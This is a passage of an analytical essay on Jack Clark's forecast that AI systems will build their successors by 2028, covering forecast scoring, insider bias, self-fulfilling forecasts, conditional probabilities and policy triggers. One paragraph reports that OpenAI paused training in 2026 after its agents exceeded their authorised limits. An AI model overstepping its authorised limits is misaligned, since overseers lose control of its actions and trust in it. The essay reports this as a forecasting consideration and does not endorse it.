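Clark's forecast has a deadline and a probability, which makes it better specified than most. The predicted event is less clear, because he worded it in two ways, one easier to satisfy than the other. Scoring the forecast in January 2029 would require him to choose one wording before then.

His evidence is mainly public, so readers can check it, but this weakens the usual reason for giving an insider extra weight. Unless private knowledge from Anthropic has influenced him in ways he doesn't mention, his argument deserves the same weight as it would from an outsider. He also relies on the combined picture from many benchmarks, but Kahneman and Klein warn that consistent but repetitive evidence makes people too confident. A model that does well on one of these computer-marked tests usually does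 well on the others, so together they are weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated findings.

Clark has written about AI every week for years, but unlike the superforecasters, he has no published score on a large set of resolved questions. In May 2026 he said he did not expect full automation that year. If he turns out to be right, we will learn almost nothing about his skill as a forecaster, since nearly everyone agreed with him.

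He co-founded Anthropic and stands to gain if investors believe that its models will soon build their successors. He calls his conclusion reluctant and spends much of the essay on the dangers. He may well be sincere, but readers can't measure how much his position has affected his estimate. They can check whether people without a stake draw the same conclusion from the same facts, and so far those people agree with him about engineering but not about research.

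The forecast isn't independent of the others either. Clark cites Cotra's expectations for time horizons and thanks several people for comments on a draft, including Chris Painter of METR, Marina Favaro of Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy while Cotra worked there. Their comments probably improved the essay, but if Clark, METR and Cotra agree, that should count as closer to one opinion than to three.

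Clark has said that if 2028 ends without such a system, he will conclude that the current approach has a basic flaw. Few forecasters make this kind of commitment, but readers can't check the forecast until the deadline. Creativity could provide an earlier test, since it was his reason for preferring 2028 to 2027. His forecast becomes more likely if AI systems begin to produce important new ideas about AI itself, and he should lower his probability if 2027 passes without any.

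These checks are a good reason to take 2028 seriously as a possibility. They give much less reason to prefer 60% to, say, 30%.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast about AI can affect AI, unlike a weather forecast, which doesn't affect the rain. Sarma and colleagues compare this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every couple of years. The semiconductor industry adopted it as a plan, and Gordon Moore said it had become more or less a "self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies expected to lose to competitors if they fell behind the curve.

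Something similar may be happening with automated AI research. Clark mentions that the company Recursive Superintelligence had just raised $500 million to pursue it, and he treats such investment as a reason to expect progress. But investors fund such companies partly because people like Clark say the goal is within reach. If the forecast comes true, it will be hard to tell how much was due to foresight and how much to the money that such forecasts helped attract.

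Kahneman and Klein describe an extreme case, a doctor in the early twentieth century who seemed to have a gift for predicting which of his patients would get typhoid. He felt each patient's tongue without washing his hands in between, so he was spreading the disease himself. Because this made his predictions come true, he had no chance to discover that his intuition was worthless.

A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. If governments read Clark's essay and restrict automated research, 2028 may pass without a successor, and he will get a bad Brier score for a warning that worked. One solution is to ask for conditional forecasts, which give the chance of an event under stated circumstances. With invented figures again, suppose the chance of a successor by the end of 2028 is 70% if development continues without a long interruption and 30% if there is one. If a long interruption has a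 25% chance, the overall forecast is

0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%

Someone who accepts both conditional figures but thinks an interruption is 60% likely should put the overall probability at 46%. The two forecasters would then agree about the technology and disagree only about politics and company policy. Conditional forecasts are also more useful to governments. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official who hears that an event has a 20% chance doesn't learn whether a particular policy would change that chance.

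Many published forecasts leave out possible interruptions to AI progress. Sarma and colleagues say their own analysis largely assumes that investment and improvement will continue, and they list several things that could prevent this, including a technical plateau, tighter credit, a public backlash and regulation.

Events in 2026 weakened this assumption. Axios reported that in August OpenAI announced it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Both announcements followed incidents in which OpenAI's agents had exceeded their authorised limits.

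A two-week pause hardly matters to a forecast that covers the 32 months from May 2026 to the end of 2028. A six-month pause at every leading company would use up almost a fifth of that time, while a pause at one company might mainly help its competitors. The reason for the pauses may matter more than their length, because more capable agents can cause more serious incidents, and interruptions may therefore become more likely as AI gets closer to automating research. In that case, a forecaster who extends a trend in capability but treats the chance of a pause as fixed would expect full automation too early.

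### Preparing for a range of dates

Since no method gives a reliable date, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to stop looking for the right one and prepare for several. They compare this with military planning, where officials don't need to agree on the probability of a war over Taiwan before they plan for one, because such a war is plausible and would have severe consequences.

Language models wrote most of the RAND team's report, so it needs careful reading. The team disclose this and say they found and corrected invented references, outdated facts and overconfident claims in the drafts. But at least one problem remains, because the published version repeats Armstrong and Sotala's claim that experts' predictions about AI were "indistinguishable" from other people's, ten years after Grace corrected it. The report's figures are best checked against the original sources, though its advice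 doesn't depend on any single figure.

Sarma and colleagues rate trends in compute and investment as robust signals, and predictions of a specific year as weak ones. They suggest that policymakers match each decision to the evidence that bears on it. For example, safety and security measures should be based on what AI systems can do, while help for workers can be based on observed changes in employment.

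They also want governments to decide in advance which events would make them reconsider. One of their examples is an AI system that completes, without help, software projects lasting several weeks. GPT-6 Astra's 50% time horizon is about one working week, so one or two more doublings would bring it close to that threshold on METR's tasks. Another example is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Whether that has already happened at Anthropic depends on the definition. Claude led 26% of the company's research in August 2026, but it did large parts of the task in over 90%. A government that adopted this trigger would have to specify which measure it was using.

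People who agree on a forecast can still prepare differently, because they have different goals and can tolerate different risks. A ministry that needs five years to train inspectors has to act on a fairly small chance of an early date, while an investor can wait for clearer evidence and sell within a day. Sarma and colleagues concede that much of the preparation they recommend may not be finished in time if AGI arrives within one to four years, as some company leaders expect, but they consider that a reason to start sooner.
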